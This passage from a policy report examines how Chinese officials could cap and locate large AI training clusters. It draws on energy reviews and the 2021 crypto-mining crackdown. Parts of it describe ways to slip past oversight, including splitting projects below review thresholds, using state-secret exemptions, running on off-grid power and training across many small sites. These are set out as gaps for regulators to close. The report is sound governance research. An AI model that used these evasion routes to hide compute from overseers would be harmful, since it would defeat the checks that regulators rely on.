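There is little evidence of how officials carried out the instruction. Reuters' sources did not name the agency that issued it, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, listed the instruction as in force in November 2025. It is unconfirmed how many projects removed chips or whether anyone checked. Reuters' review of tenders a month later found the plan to install H200 servers for state-owned China Unicom. That project may have had no state funding or been too far along for the instruction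 to apply, but the plan is a reason not to assume that every foreign chip was removed.

The instruction also had powerful supporters because it sent business to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. A cap on computing would reduce their sales.

### How a cap in megawatts wears away

The existing levers all work on energy, so the easiest cap to write would be one in megawatts. But newer chips do more computing with the same power. Suppose the computing that a site gets from each watt grows 1.6 times a year, an illustrative rate. The doubling time is then

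ln 2 ÷ ln 1.6 = 1.47 years, or about 18 months.

A cap of 15.6 MW would at first limit a site to 10,000 H100s, assuming a PUE of 1.2. The table shows how the site's computing would change under that cap if it always had the newest chips, and how far the cap would have to fall to keep computing constant.

| Years after the cap | Computing under 15.6 MW, in H100-equivalents | Load needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents | Energy per year at that load | Reviewer in Inner Mongolia |
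|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 15.6 MW | 16,800 tce | Region |
| 1 | 16,000 | 9.8 MW | 10,500 tce | Region |
| 2 | 25,600 | 6.1 MW | 6,600 tce | City |
| 3 | 41,000 | 3.8 MW | 4,100 tce | County |
| 5 | 105,000 | 1.5 MW | 1,600 tce | County |
| 6 | 168,000 | 0.93 MW | 1,000 tce | At the edge of needing no review |

To keep computing power constant, officials would have to cut the permitted load by 37.5% every year. They would also have to lower the review thresholds. Otherwise, within about six years, a company could build the equivalent of today's 10,000-chip cluster by filing only a declaration form.

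In practice the erosion would be slower and less even. Owners don't replace all their chips every year, and limits on the supply of advanced chips could slow upgrades at Chinese sites. The same limits could also cause sudden jumps in computing, since a site that replaced Huawei's Ascend 910Cs with H100s would gain over 40% more computing at the same power. If officials treated such a replacement as a change of energy-using equipment, the owner would need a new decision, and officials could lower the permitted load then.

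The alternative is to restate the cap in chips or H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for data centers, partly because chips are closer to the activity governments want to regulate and come from a narrow supply chain. In their low-technology version, inspectors count the chips in a building and install cameras to confirm that none leave. They think inspectors could start immediately if governments gave them access. Megawatts would still be a useful check, since a site drawing 50 MW can't plausibly have only 10,000 H100s.

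A cap measured in chips would also need revising, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. But officials would not have to revise it every time a manufacturer released a more efficient chip.

### Why officials might not use these powers

National policy favors building. In March 2026, the government's annual work report called for very large AI clusters to grow alongside their power supply, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). Global Times reported that China expects to invest more than 5 trillion yuan in its power grid between 2026 and 2030. New rules on direct connections to wind and solar plants give computing facilities priority, according to 陈.

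Local governments have more immediate reasons not to close a site. Chongqing's plan commits the city to more than triple its schedulable AI computing between 2025 and 2027, so closing a large cluster would set back the city's own target. China Information News reports that Jiujiang's investment fund invests mainly in power and computing infrastructure, so the city could lose its own money if it shut a site the fund had backed.

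Under Inner Mongolia's measures, the local energy office handles violations, even at sites that a higher level approved. If a district stood to lose 180 million yuan a year in tax from an 18 MW data center, the minimum in Shanghai's 2022 terms, its officials would have a strong reason to accept a lenient correction plan. Higher levels have some leverage over local officials, because the region counts inspection results when it assesses localities on their energy and carbon goals, and officials who approve a government-funded project without an energy review face disciplinary action.

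According to UNEP's abstract, one aim of Order No. 31 is to shift from controlling energy to controlling carbon. That shift weakens the case for limiting a site's size, because an extra megawatt from a wind farm counts against a province's limit on total energy use but adds almost nothing to its carbon emissions. Officials could still order a wind-powered site to correct an overrun of its approved energy use, but they would have less reason to ask for a smaller site during the review.

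Caixin Global describes an extreme example, an underwater data center ten kilometers off Shanghai that takes its power directly from offshore wind, uses the sea for cooling and has a claimed PUE of 1.15. Its operator could build a version a hundred times larger without breaching an efficiency limit or adding much to the city's carbon emissions.

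## The shutdown of cryptocurrency mining as a test

In 2021, China set out to close every cryptocurrency mine in the country. A mine is a site full of machines that compete to solve arithmetic puzzles and win new coins. A miner's chance of winning depends on how much computing the machines do, so mines use a lot of electricity and tend to cluster where it is cheap. The campaign, in which officials relied partly on electricity records, is the closest any Chinese campaign has come to finding large computing sites nationwide and switching them off.

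### From higher prices to a ban

In August 2020, Inner Mongolia's industry department told Inner Mongolia Power Group to stop giving 21 cryptocurrency mines discounted electricity, according to The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region are set to face* (2020). Their owners included Bitmain and Ebang, which make mining machines, and the state-owned carrier China Telecom. Officials could probably name the mines easily because the owners had signed up for the discount. The region later ordered all its cryptocurrency mines to close to meet its environmental targets.

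The campaign became national in May 2021, when a State Council committee on financial stability called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. Officials were also worried because they had concluded that Bitcoin mining was raising demand for coal in some areas and encouraging illegal extraction, according to Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021).

Qinghai and Yunnan also acted against mines. Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydropower, had been more lenient, but Ye and Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that the province ordered all mining to stop in June. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that Sichuan's officials had identified 26 suspected mines and planned to close those they could confirm.

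In September, the NDRC and ten other agencies published a national notice that banned new mines and told local governments to phase out existing ones. The notice also added mining to the list of industries that the government wants to eliminate, barred banks from serving mines, and barred power plants from supplying them directly, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that the ban on new mines also became a criterion for judging how well local governments saved energy.

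Mines awaiting closure had to pay at least 0.30 yuan extra per kWh. Several places charged more:

| Place | Surcharge or special rate per kWh |
|---|---|
| National minimum | 0.30 yuan extra |
| Tianjin | 0.50 yuan extra |
| Hainan | 0.80 yuan extra |
| Inner Mongolia | 1 yuan extra |
| Sichuan | 2 yuan extra |
| Guizhou | A rate of 2 yuan, backdated over the mine's time in operation |

Businesses in Sichuan and Inner Mongolia normally paid about 0.6 to 0.8 yuan, so the surcharge more than doubled a mine's electricity price. Tianjin also planned to send grid companies a list of miners to charge, according to Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site. An agency that wanted to cap AI clusters could likewise send grid companies a list of sites.

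### Mines posing as data centers

The notice prohibited mining under the name of a data center, and officials had to search big data parks and high-tech zones for hidden mines. Data center operators also had to promise in writing not to mine.

In June 2022, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and the city's planning agency told data center operators to check their sites, stop any mining there, including by customers, and then return a stamped pledge by June 25. Officials would record the pledge in the city's public credit system and could charge violators more for electricity. Making operators answer for their customers would also help identify AI training clusters, because energy reviews don't require information about tenants.

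Gansu specifically banned mining in the server rooms of the East Data West Computing program, as Forkast's *Gansu Province warns no crypto mining within national data centers* reported.

### How inspectors found them

Several agencies searched for cryptocurrency mining at once, according to Science and Technology Daily's *密织防范网络，淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”* (2022). Market regulators checked company registrations, power departments looked for abnormal electricity use, telecommunications regulators examined network traffic, and banks watched for unusual payments.

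Network traffic was especially useful for finding small mines. Most miners join a mining pool, an online service that combines their computing power and splits the rewards. Officials knew the network addresses of the big pools. The state-owned carriers could tell them which customers connected to those addresses, as a miner explained in The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021). Carriers phoned some suspects and then sent staff to inspect. A customer's location could also lead investigators to an electricity account, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021).

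This method produced many false alarms. Forkast reported that an investigation in Zhejiang linked 183 addresses to 78 state-owned entities. Inspectors found that 34 of the entities were mining deliberately, while 32 had computers infected with software that mined for someone else. After higher authorities reported mining on its network, Peking University (2021) found that most of the machines involved were infected.

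Abnormal electricity use was a better clue to larger mines, but miners found ways to hide it. Some ran their machines for only part of the week, and others made deals with factories that already used a lot of power. Forkast reported that a mine in Guangzhou with 190 machines, disguised as electric vehicle charging stations, ran for more than 1,000 hours before officials found it. Charging stations also use a lot of power, so high consumption would have been expected there.

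Members of the public also helped. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) reported that one region had opened a platform for tips about mining. Lawsuits could expose mines too. After two companies went to court in Beijing over a mining contract, the judges alerted Sichuan's planning agency, and the mines involved were soon demolished.

Inspectors may have found mines through energy review files, but this is unconfirmed. Grid data clearly helped them find some. No published count separates those mines from the ones found through network addresses or tips.

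### What the provinces counted

Provinces published different kinds of figures. The average loads below are calculated from the energy totals that officials reported.

| Province or region | What officials reported | Average load |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 45 projects closed in the first nine months of 2021, saving up to 6.58 billion kWh a year | 751 MW |
| Yunnan | Illegal supply from small hydropower plants ended by December 2021, saving about 2 billion kWh a year | 228 MW |
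| Jiangsu | 4,502 network addresses, using 260,000 kWh a day | 10.8 MW |
| Zhejiang | 4,699 network addresses in July 2021 | Not published |
| Sichuan | 26 suspected projects in June 2021 | Not published |

The mines closed in Inner Mongolia averaged about 17 MW each, close to what a cluster of 10,000 H100s needs. Each would have used about 18,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, measured by heat content, which is enough to need regional approval under today's rules. Officials therefore found and closed dozens of sites of roughly the size that matters most for AI, which is good evidence for the location test. However, the figure for electricity savings was theoretical, and some mines may have been running below capacity.

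In Jiangsu, officials found much smaller operations. The 4,502 addresses used an average of 2.4 kW each, slightly less than one standard rack, and together used less power than a cluster of 10,000 H100s. About a fifth belonged to public institutions.

Inspectors kept finding mines after the first wave of closures. In Inner Mongolia, they seized 10,100 machines from a government-run technology park, according to CoinGeek, citing Xinhua. Forkast's *China seizes over 3,500 Bitcoin mining rigs, hikes electricity rates* reported the seizure of 2,957 machines in Dongguan and 554 in Yunfu, both in Guangdong.

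### How much mining survived

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, publishes the best-known estimates of mining by country. They give each country's share of the hash rate, the computing devoted to Bitcoin. The 2025 figure in the table comes from a different organization, Hashrate Index, so it isn't strictly comparable.

| Date | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
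| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

China's share was already falling before the ban, partly because mining was growing elsewhere. The Cambridge researchers calculated the shares from location data supplied by four mining pools, which accounted for about 37% of the world's Bitcoin computing (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). The estimates would be inaccurate if Chinese miners were more or less common in other pools.

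Miners could also hide their location by connecting through another country. The data put several percent of the world's mining in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mines. Hidden locations probably also explain much of the sudden return of mining in China in September 2021. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the researchers doubted that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. They thought it more likely that many had never stopped and had used foreign connections until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

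The zero for July and August therefore exaggerates the ban's success, but a great deal of mining did stop. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the world's total Bitcoin computing fell by 38% in June 2021. Miners can't cause a fall in the total by disguising their location. The total had almost fully recovered by the end of the year, as miners moved machines abroad or switched them back on.

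A fifth of the world's mining is a very large load to miss. The Cambridge group later estimated that Bitcoin used 95.5 billion kWh in 2022. If China had 21.1% of the mining and its machines were of average efficiency, its mines drew about 2.3 GW, nearly as much as 150 clusters of 10,000 H100s each. Science and Technology Daily wrote that large mines had basically disappeared by the end of 2021. The newspaper and the Cambridge group could both be right if the surviving mines were small and scattered or used power from outside the public grid, as the Cambridge researchers believed.

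Another count suggests a lower figure. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021, according to Forkast. At Jiangsu's average of 2.4 kW each, those addresses would have drawn about 260 MW. But a single address can serve thousands of machines, and Qihoo would have missed miners who hid their traffic, so the true load may well have been much higher.

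### The later rebound

Mining was growing again by late 2025. China had 14% of the world's Bitcoin computing at the end of October, the third-largest share, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025). Channels Television's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025) reported an estimate of 15 to 20% from the data company CryptoQuant.

Equipment sales also suggest a recovery. Spirkovski reports in *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* that the mining-machine maker Canaan earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. The sales figures are independent of the location data, but they don't show where buyers used the machines.

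Miners took advantage of cheap electricity and a data center boom in energy-rich provinces. New data centers add large, steady loads to the local grid, which may make it harder to identify a mine by its electricity use. Officials looking for unapproved AI clusters in the same provinces would have a similar problem.

In December 2025, the head of the chip company Nano Labs estimated that 400,000 machines in Xinjiang had gone offline, according to Asianet Newsable. If each used 3 kW, they would have used 1.2 GW in total. But miners elsewhere were also cutting back because revenue was falling. The estimate came from one executive, and the number of machines officials shut down is unconfirmed. No newer figure for China's share is available.

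### The mine in Fuzhou

Xiao Yi was the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province (not the better-known Fuzhou in Fujian), from 2015 to May 2021. A city's party secretary is its most powerful official and can overrule the mayor. Xiao wanted to build up a digital economy, and around the end of 2017 he and a businessman, Lin Qingxing, went to Germany and signed an agreement with Genesis Mining, then one of the largest Bitcoin mining companies, according to The Block (2021).

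Lin's company in Fuzhou, Genesis Technology, ran about 160,000 mining machines between 2017 and 2020. It used 10% of the city's electricity over that period, according to ChainCatcher. Xiao knew what the machines were for but presented the company as a model big data and cloud computing business. He told it to "put up a performance" when other officials came to visit or inspect, according to the South China Morning Post's account of a state television program. The city also gave mining companies subsidies, funding and guaranteed electricity, CoinGeek reported, citing state media.

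According to some accounts, local agencies also altered statistics and put the company's electricity in a different category to hide how much it used. These details are unconfirmed, but if they are true, the meters could have been accurate while the records that higher officials saw were false.

The party's anti-corruption agency announced Xiao's expulsion in November 2021, accusing him of taking bribes and supporting mining against government policy, according to Bloomberg (2021). He pleaded guilty the next year. In August 2023, a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for abuse of power and for taking more than 125 million yuan in bribes, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). Caixin's *Senior Provincial Official Pleads Guilty to Graft and Flouting Crypto Ban* (2022) describes him helping others win construction contracts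 and promotions over 13 years, so the sentence was for much more than the mine.

Local officials knew where the mine was and who ran it, and the grid company can hardly have overlooked a tenth of the city's demand. The mine kept running because the person with the most power to close it was protecting it. A compute registry that relied on entries from city governments would have the same weakness. Officials in Beijing could reduce that weakness by getting meter readings directly from the grid companies and sending inspectors from outside the province.

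### What carries over to AI

A large training cluster should be easier to find than most of the mines that survived. Mining machines work independently and send very little data, so miners could spread them across homes, offices and factories. In Jiangsu, traffic to mining pools averaged about 30 kilobits a second per address, roughly what an old dial-up modem could carry. A training cluster's chips need fast links to one another, so developers normally keep them together in a building with a large power connection. Inspectors in Inner Mongolia closed 45 mining sites of that kind in nine months.

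But officials would lose one of their best methods for finding miners, who have to keep contacting a pool, often at a known address. A training cluster does most of its communication internally and has no equivalent outside contact. Officials would also learn less from a site visit. A specialized Bitcoin machine can do little except mine, so its purpose is clear once an inspector finds it. AI chips have many permitted uses, so an inspector enforcing a cap would have to establish how many a site had and perhaps what they were being used for.

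Mining machines were also easier to move than AI servers. Every year before the ban, miners took their equipment from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. Rauchs reported that during the 2020 season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. A registry updated once a year would have placed many of those machines in the wrong province. After the ban, The Information reported, some miners sold their machines or sent them to Kazakhstan. AI servers can be moved, but they need cooling, fast networks and a large power supply at the new site, so a seasonal migration is unlikely.

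The price penalties would be much weaker against AI. The 190 machines in Guangzhou were worth over 5 million yuan, or about 26,000 yuan each. If such a machine uses 3 kW, a surcharge of 2 yuan per kWh costs its owner about 53,000 yuan a year, twice what the machine is worth. For an Nvidia H200 chip, the same surcharge would cost about 9% of the purchase price a year. Closing a site would hurt an AI company more than a cryptocurrency miner, since 10,000 H200s cost about 3 billion yuan. The company would therefore have a strong reason to fight the order or look for an exemption.

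AI developers are generally easier to identify than underground cryptocurrency miners. They promote their models, hire researchers and look for investors, so a large developer could hardly deny that it trains models. Officials would still have to find out where it trains them, which would be harder if the developer rented its chips.

The biggest difference is political. Beijing regarded mining as a waste of electricity that contributed little to the economy, and it judged local governments partly on whether they kept new mines out. Beijing wants more AI computing. It would have to change how it assesses local officials before it could enforce a cap as strictly as the mining ban.

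## Which clusters the records miss

A government could enforce a cap only on the clusters it knew about. Some clusters are missing from China's records because the rules don't require an energy review for them. Others have a file, but nothing in it shows that they use AI chips. The estimates here assume H100s running at full power all year and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, or 1.56 kW per chip including cooling.

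### Sites that only file a declaration

A site that uses less than 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year, roughly the consumption of 600 H100s, needs no energy review. That many chips is enough for serious AI work. The chips DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1 would have used less energy than this, as would the servers planned for Binhai County.

Small projects still leave a record. Shaanxi requires them to report their energy use on the province's online investment platform. The company also uploads a signed commitment that lists the main energy-using equipment and its legal representative's identity number. Officials must regularly check these filings and publish information about them. In Inner Mongolia, a company that files a declaration also promises to cooperate with inspections. But nobody appraises the energy forecast before construction, so a figure far too low could go unnoticed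 until someone compared it with an electricity bill.

Such sites are also too small for MIIT's efficiency inspections, so officials would not receive the forms that cover GPU servers and AI training. In a city with rules like Xiamen's, a center that rents out computing might still report each chip individually. Elsewhere, the best record is probably the grid company's, which would show a business drawing a little over 0.9 MW day and night.

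### Divided projects

A company could also register one cluster as several projects to put each in a lower review tier. In Inner Mongolia, a city would review two projects with 5,000 H100s each, which would use about 8,400 tce apiece, while the region would review a single project with all 10,000. Both halves would still have files, but the region would not review them, and the city reviewers might not see that they belonged together. Only projects with fewer than about 600 H100s would avoid review.

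Shaanxi has the same ban on splitting projects as Inner Mongolia, where a company that breaks it loses its approval. But Inner Mongolia's measures don't define where one project ends and another begins. Companies have ordinary reasons to build in phases, and officials would have to show that a company had divided the project to avoid review.

Lingang Computing's two allocations in Shanghai and the eight operators in Yiwu County show how hard it could be to identify related projects, though neither case is evidence of wrongdoing. An official could look for them by comparing addresses, owners' credit codes and grid connections, since neighboring halls often share a substation.

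A project can sometimes be approved below its usual tier even if it isn't split. If reviewers in Shaanxi raise a project's forecast to no more than 10% above the next tier's threshold, the lower office can still approve the project and send the higher office a copy. A city could therefore approve a site with about 6,500 H100s. Shaanxi also gives its free trade zone the province's review powers for most projects inside the zone, so someone searching only the province's files might miss a large cluster there.

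### State secrets

The exemption for state secrets has no size limit, so even a cluster of 100,000 H100s could be missing from the energy review files. In Inner Mongolia, an exempt cluster would not need a declaration form either. The requirement in Shaanxi is less clear, because its two form templates are for small projects and for industries with simple energy use, and neither suits a secret project. No Chinese training cluster has been confirmed to have used the exemption.

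The central government presumably knows about clusters its own agencies run, even if the NDRC has no file on them, so the exemption is a bigger problem for a foreign government that wants to verify a Chinese cap. Scher and Thiergart advise states not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, partly because inspectors would have trouble getting in.

A secret site still needs chips, electricity and cooling, so its owner would leave traces in purchase records and probably a grid account, though it is unconfirmed whether grid companies keep such customers in their ordinary systems. Foreign satellites might also detect the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them. They could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be hard to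 conceal.

### Chips in halls that already have approval

Installing new chips in an existing data center can change its use without a new building or address. Suppose a hall is approved for an average load of 20 MW, and its ordinary servers use only half of that. The other 10 MW could power about 6,400 H100s without exceeding the site's approved energy use. China has plenty of this spare capacity on paper, since its computing equipment drew less than half of the racks' nominal power in 2025.

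The owner has to tell the reviewers about a change only if it counts as major. Under Inner Mongolia's measures, major changes include new energy-using equipment and anything else that departs substantially from the energy report, so installing thousands of AI servers instead of ordinary ones would seem to qualify. If the change comes before or during construction, the reviewing office either accepts it or conducts a new review.

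A different article lets officials order a correction after a major change at a site already in operation, but it cites the wrong article for the definition of a major change. Shaanxi's rules cite the article with the same number in the national order, so Inner Mongolia may have copied the reference without adjusting it. The intention is clear enough, though an owner could use the mistake in a dispute.

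Beijing encourages such conversions, and the city's ledger of data centers could record them. Elsewhere, the next MIIT inspection might show a larger share of GPU servers, and a grid company might see the load climb. But if a company replaced old servers with AI servers that drew the same power, the load would not rise, and officials would need an equipment list to notice the change.

### Factories, campuses and hospitals

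The energy review covers all fixed-asset investment, so a hospital that builds a 2 MW computing center needs a review just as a data center company does. But the hospital may include the center in a larger project and file the whole project under the name of a new wing. The number of chips that could go unnoticed this way depends on the host. A big hospital could plausibly fit several hundred H100s into its ordinary electricity use, while a smelter drawing 500 MW could add 10,000 and increase its load by only 3%.

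Chinese records include some computing belonging to other kinds of organization, such as the BOE subsidiary's center that Beijing's inspectors checked. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in the contracts of universities and research institutions, which would fill only seven eight-chip servers even if one buyer had received them all.

Purchases are probably the best lead at such places, followed by meters on individual buildings. A hospital uses less electricity at night, so a cluster running around the clock would raise the lowest reading of the day as much as the highest. That clue would be less useful at a chemical plant that never shuts down.

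### Sites with their own power

A cluster that generates its own electricity may barely appear in a grid company's readings. It is still subject to the same laws as any other cluster, and in Inner Mongolia the owner of a wind-powered site must include the site's total electricity use in the energy report, not only what it buys from the grid.

Power from outside the ordinary market can run a large number of chips, depending on the power plant. Small hydropower plants in Yunnan illegally supplied cryptocurrency mines with enough electricity to run about 146,000 H100s, though those mines were probably spread over many places.

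Koopmanschap and Barten think that generating power off the grid makes it relatively easy to defeat electricity monitoring at any scale, but it leaves other traces. Wind and solar plants need land and permits, and gas generators need fuel deliveries. A developer relying on wind and solar also needs large batteries or a backup grid connection to keep its chips running on windless nights. It is easier to spot a wind farm with no obvious customer in satellite images than to identify a building full of servers.

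### What a power reading shows at each size

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could estimate a site's computing from its energy use. They cautioned that coarse measurements might catch only large violations, and that the method is weaker when a developer spreads computing over smaller sites. As a precedent, they cited economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that officials had exaggerated the growth.

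Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about finding secret data centers by their power use. They estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and consider this probably too little for the method to work. When they wrote, over 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI, so a search based on power would mostly turn up the wrong sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper has the most detailed comparison by size. They look for a load that is high, constant and similar by day and night, then consider which other kinds of facility have one. The last column adds the review that a site of each size would need in Inner Mongolia.

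| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Load | Other users with a similar load | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses | Region |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, supermarkets, telephone exchanges | County |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or telephone equipment | None; declaration only |

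A grid company can easily spot a 10 MW customer but can't tell from the size of the load that it is an AI cluster. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, likely an undercount because it misses some Chinese sites. Cryptocurrency mines can also be mistaken for AI clusters, and 137 have been identified in the United States alone. At 0.1 MW, millions of customers in the United States have similar loads.

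Satellites help most at the top of this range. A 10 MW data center can fit on about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are unusual on a building that small. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's or a hotel's, and a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container. In one test, a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single test, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

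These papers are mostly about a government searching in another country with little cooperation from that country. Chinese officials searching at home have customer names, approval files and the power to enter a building. If a 10 MW customer has approval for a paper mill, an inspector can check whether the mill produces paper. Electricity data are therefore more useful to them than the papers suggest, at least where a cluster is the only plausible explanation for the load. The hardest clusters to find are those inside sites that would be expected to use a lot of power anyway.

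Scher and Thiergart themselves write that a focus on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation.

### The floor compared with proposed international limits

The strictest proposal would cover clusters far too small for China's energy reviews. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organization, would require monitoring of any set of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. With cooling, they draw about 25 kW and use about 27 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year, less than 3% of the amount that triggers a review.

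The limit is so low because the draft would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s at 40% of their rated speed would need about five years for a run of that size, so an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be impractical. A site just under 1,000 tce could finish one in seven weeks. China would therefore have declaration forms, but no reviews, for clusters that could be used to break the draft's most important rule.

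Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in other proposals. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a license for clusters that reach 10¹⁷ operations a second and ban those above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. The table converts these speeds to numbers of H100s, assuming 16-bit precision. The numbers would change if the proposals meant another precision.

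| Proposed limit | H100s | Load | Energy per year | Review in Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 16 | 25 kW | 27 tce | None; declaration only |
| *A Narrow Path*, license | 100 | 156 kW | 170 tce | None; declaration only |
| *Keep the Future Human*, license | 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 1,700 tce | County |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10,000 | 15.6 MW | 16,800 tce | Region |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 100,000 | 156 MW | 168,000 tce | Region |

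Energy reviews would therefore cover clusters large enough for the proposals to ban, but only some of those that would need a license or monitoring. A server purchase at the lowest limit might not appear in the investment records, because a company could buy two or three servers for an office without registering a project.

The MIRI draft would also require information that Chinese energy files lack. Each country would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The draft also limits the chips' combined memory, because a site with more memory can hold a larger model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. An official could work out the memory from a list of chip models like Xiamen's, but not from a yearly energy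 figure.

Any fixed limit would also miss more clusters over time. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year as methods improve. If computing per watt also grew 1.6-fold each year, the electricity needed would fall almost fivefold a year. A model that today needs a cluster of 29,000 H100s, using about 49,000 tce a year, would within two and a half years need one using less than 1,000 tce a year. Neither trend is certain to continue, and the draft would restrict AI research partly to slow the improvement in methods.

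### Training spread over several sites

The analysis so far has considered each site separately, but a developer can train one model on chips at several sites. A run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days needs about 2,900 H100s, which could fit in five sites that are each just under 1,000 tce. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would need about fifty such sites. These are minimums because they assume that the distance between sites does not slow training.

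Distance matters because chips training a model together have to keep exchanging results. Links inside modern data centers carry 400 gigabits a second or more, thousands of times as much as an ordinary broadband connection. If chips in different cities had to exchange everything after each step, they would be idle most of the time.

A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) reduces the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average them and continue from the result. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good changes can be worse than any one of them. This problem grows as a developer adds sites. Small sites also have less memory, which limits the size of the model they can train.

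According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the largest published run of this type produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a seventh as many as DeepSeek-V3 and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, so slow connections caused little delay at that scale. The model matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, an older Meta model of similar size. H100s in one data center could have done the same number of operations with about 64 tce of electricity.

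Nobody has published a run of this type near 10²⁵ operations, so estimates for larger runs depend on simulations. Rahman finds that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed existing legal training thresholds using only clusters below every proposed reporting limit, though with heavy losses at the largest scales. For a run of 10²⁵ operations over ordinary broadband, he puts the cost at about three times that of training in one place. He extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters to up to 250 times more copies. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which may be optimistic.

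The penalty would probably be smaller with fewer, larger sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, acting together as a cluster of 100,000, and suppose that this costs 30% more than using one site. If splitting the work across the five small sites also added 30%, the developer would need six or seven to finish on time. If it tripled the cost, the developer would need about fifteen, or could run the original five for most of a year.

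Large developers have long trained models across more than one data center. Scher and Thiergart quote Google's account of training its first Gemini models in several at once, over its own fast network. Rahman cites a study that found it technically feasible to use 23 large data centers as a single training system, linked by 4,800 km of fiber and drawing 10 GW in total. Chinese developers' and telecommunications companies' results with long-distance training are unconfirmed. The national program to connect the hubs' data centers could make such training easier for them.

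Training across large sites interferes more with enforcing a cap than with finding clusters. Each of the 20 data centers in Scher and Thiergart's example would need a city-level review in Inner Mongolia. If they were in 20 cities, officials would have 20 files and nothing to indicate that the sites were training one model. The energy report doesn't have to list network links to other sites. If a cap applied to each site rather than to the company or the training run, a company could therefore stay below it at every site and still exceed it in total.

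*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. It calls the assumption that advanced training takes place in large, identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile" and warns that it could fail within a decade. The paper also cites Mueller's more skeptical view that AI computing is simply distributed computing, which governments could control only by controlling all such infrastructure.

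*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, considers several responses. A government could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which monitoring begins, but a lower threshold would subject more people to more intrusive checks. It could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent developer might disguise it.

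### What many sites leave behind

Spreading a training run over many sites makes each one harder to notice, but it also makes the operation as a whole harder to keep secret. Rahman points out that a developer with hundreds of sites needs far more workers to find buildings and to install and repair servers than one with a single data center, and that every worker is a possible informant. Training this way is also inefficient, so the developer has to buy more chips for the same result. At the largest scales, these purchases cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and investigators can look for them in financial records.

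Rahman rates how well different measures would work against a private developer and against a state:

| Measure | Against a private developer | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
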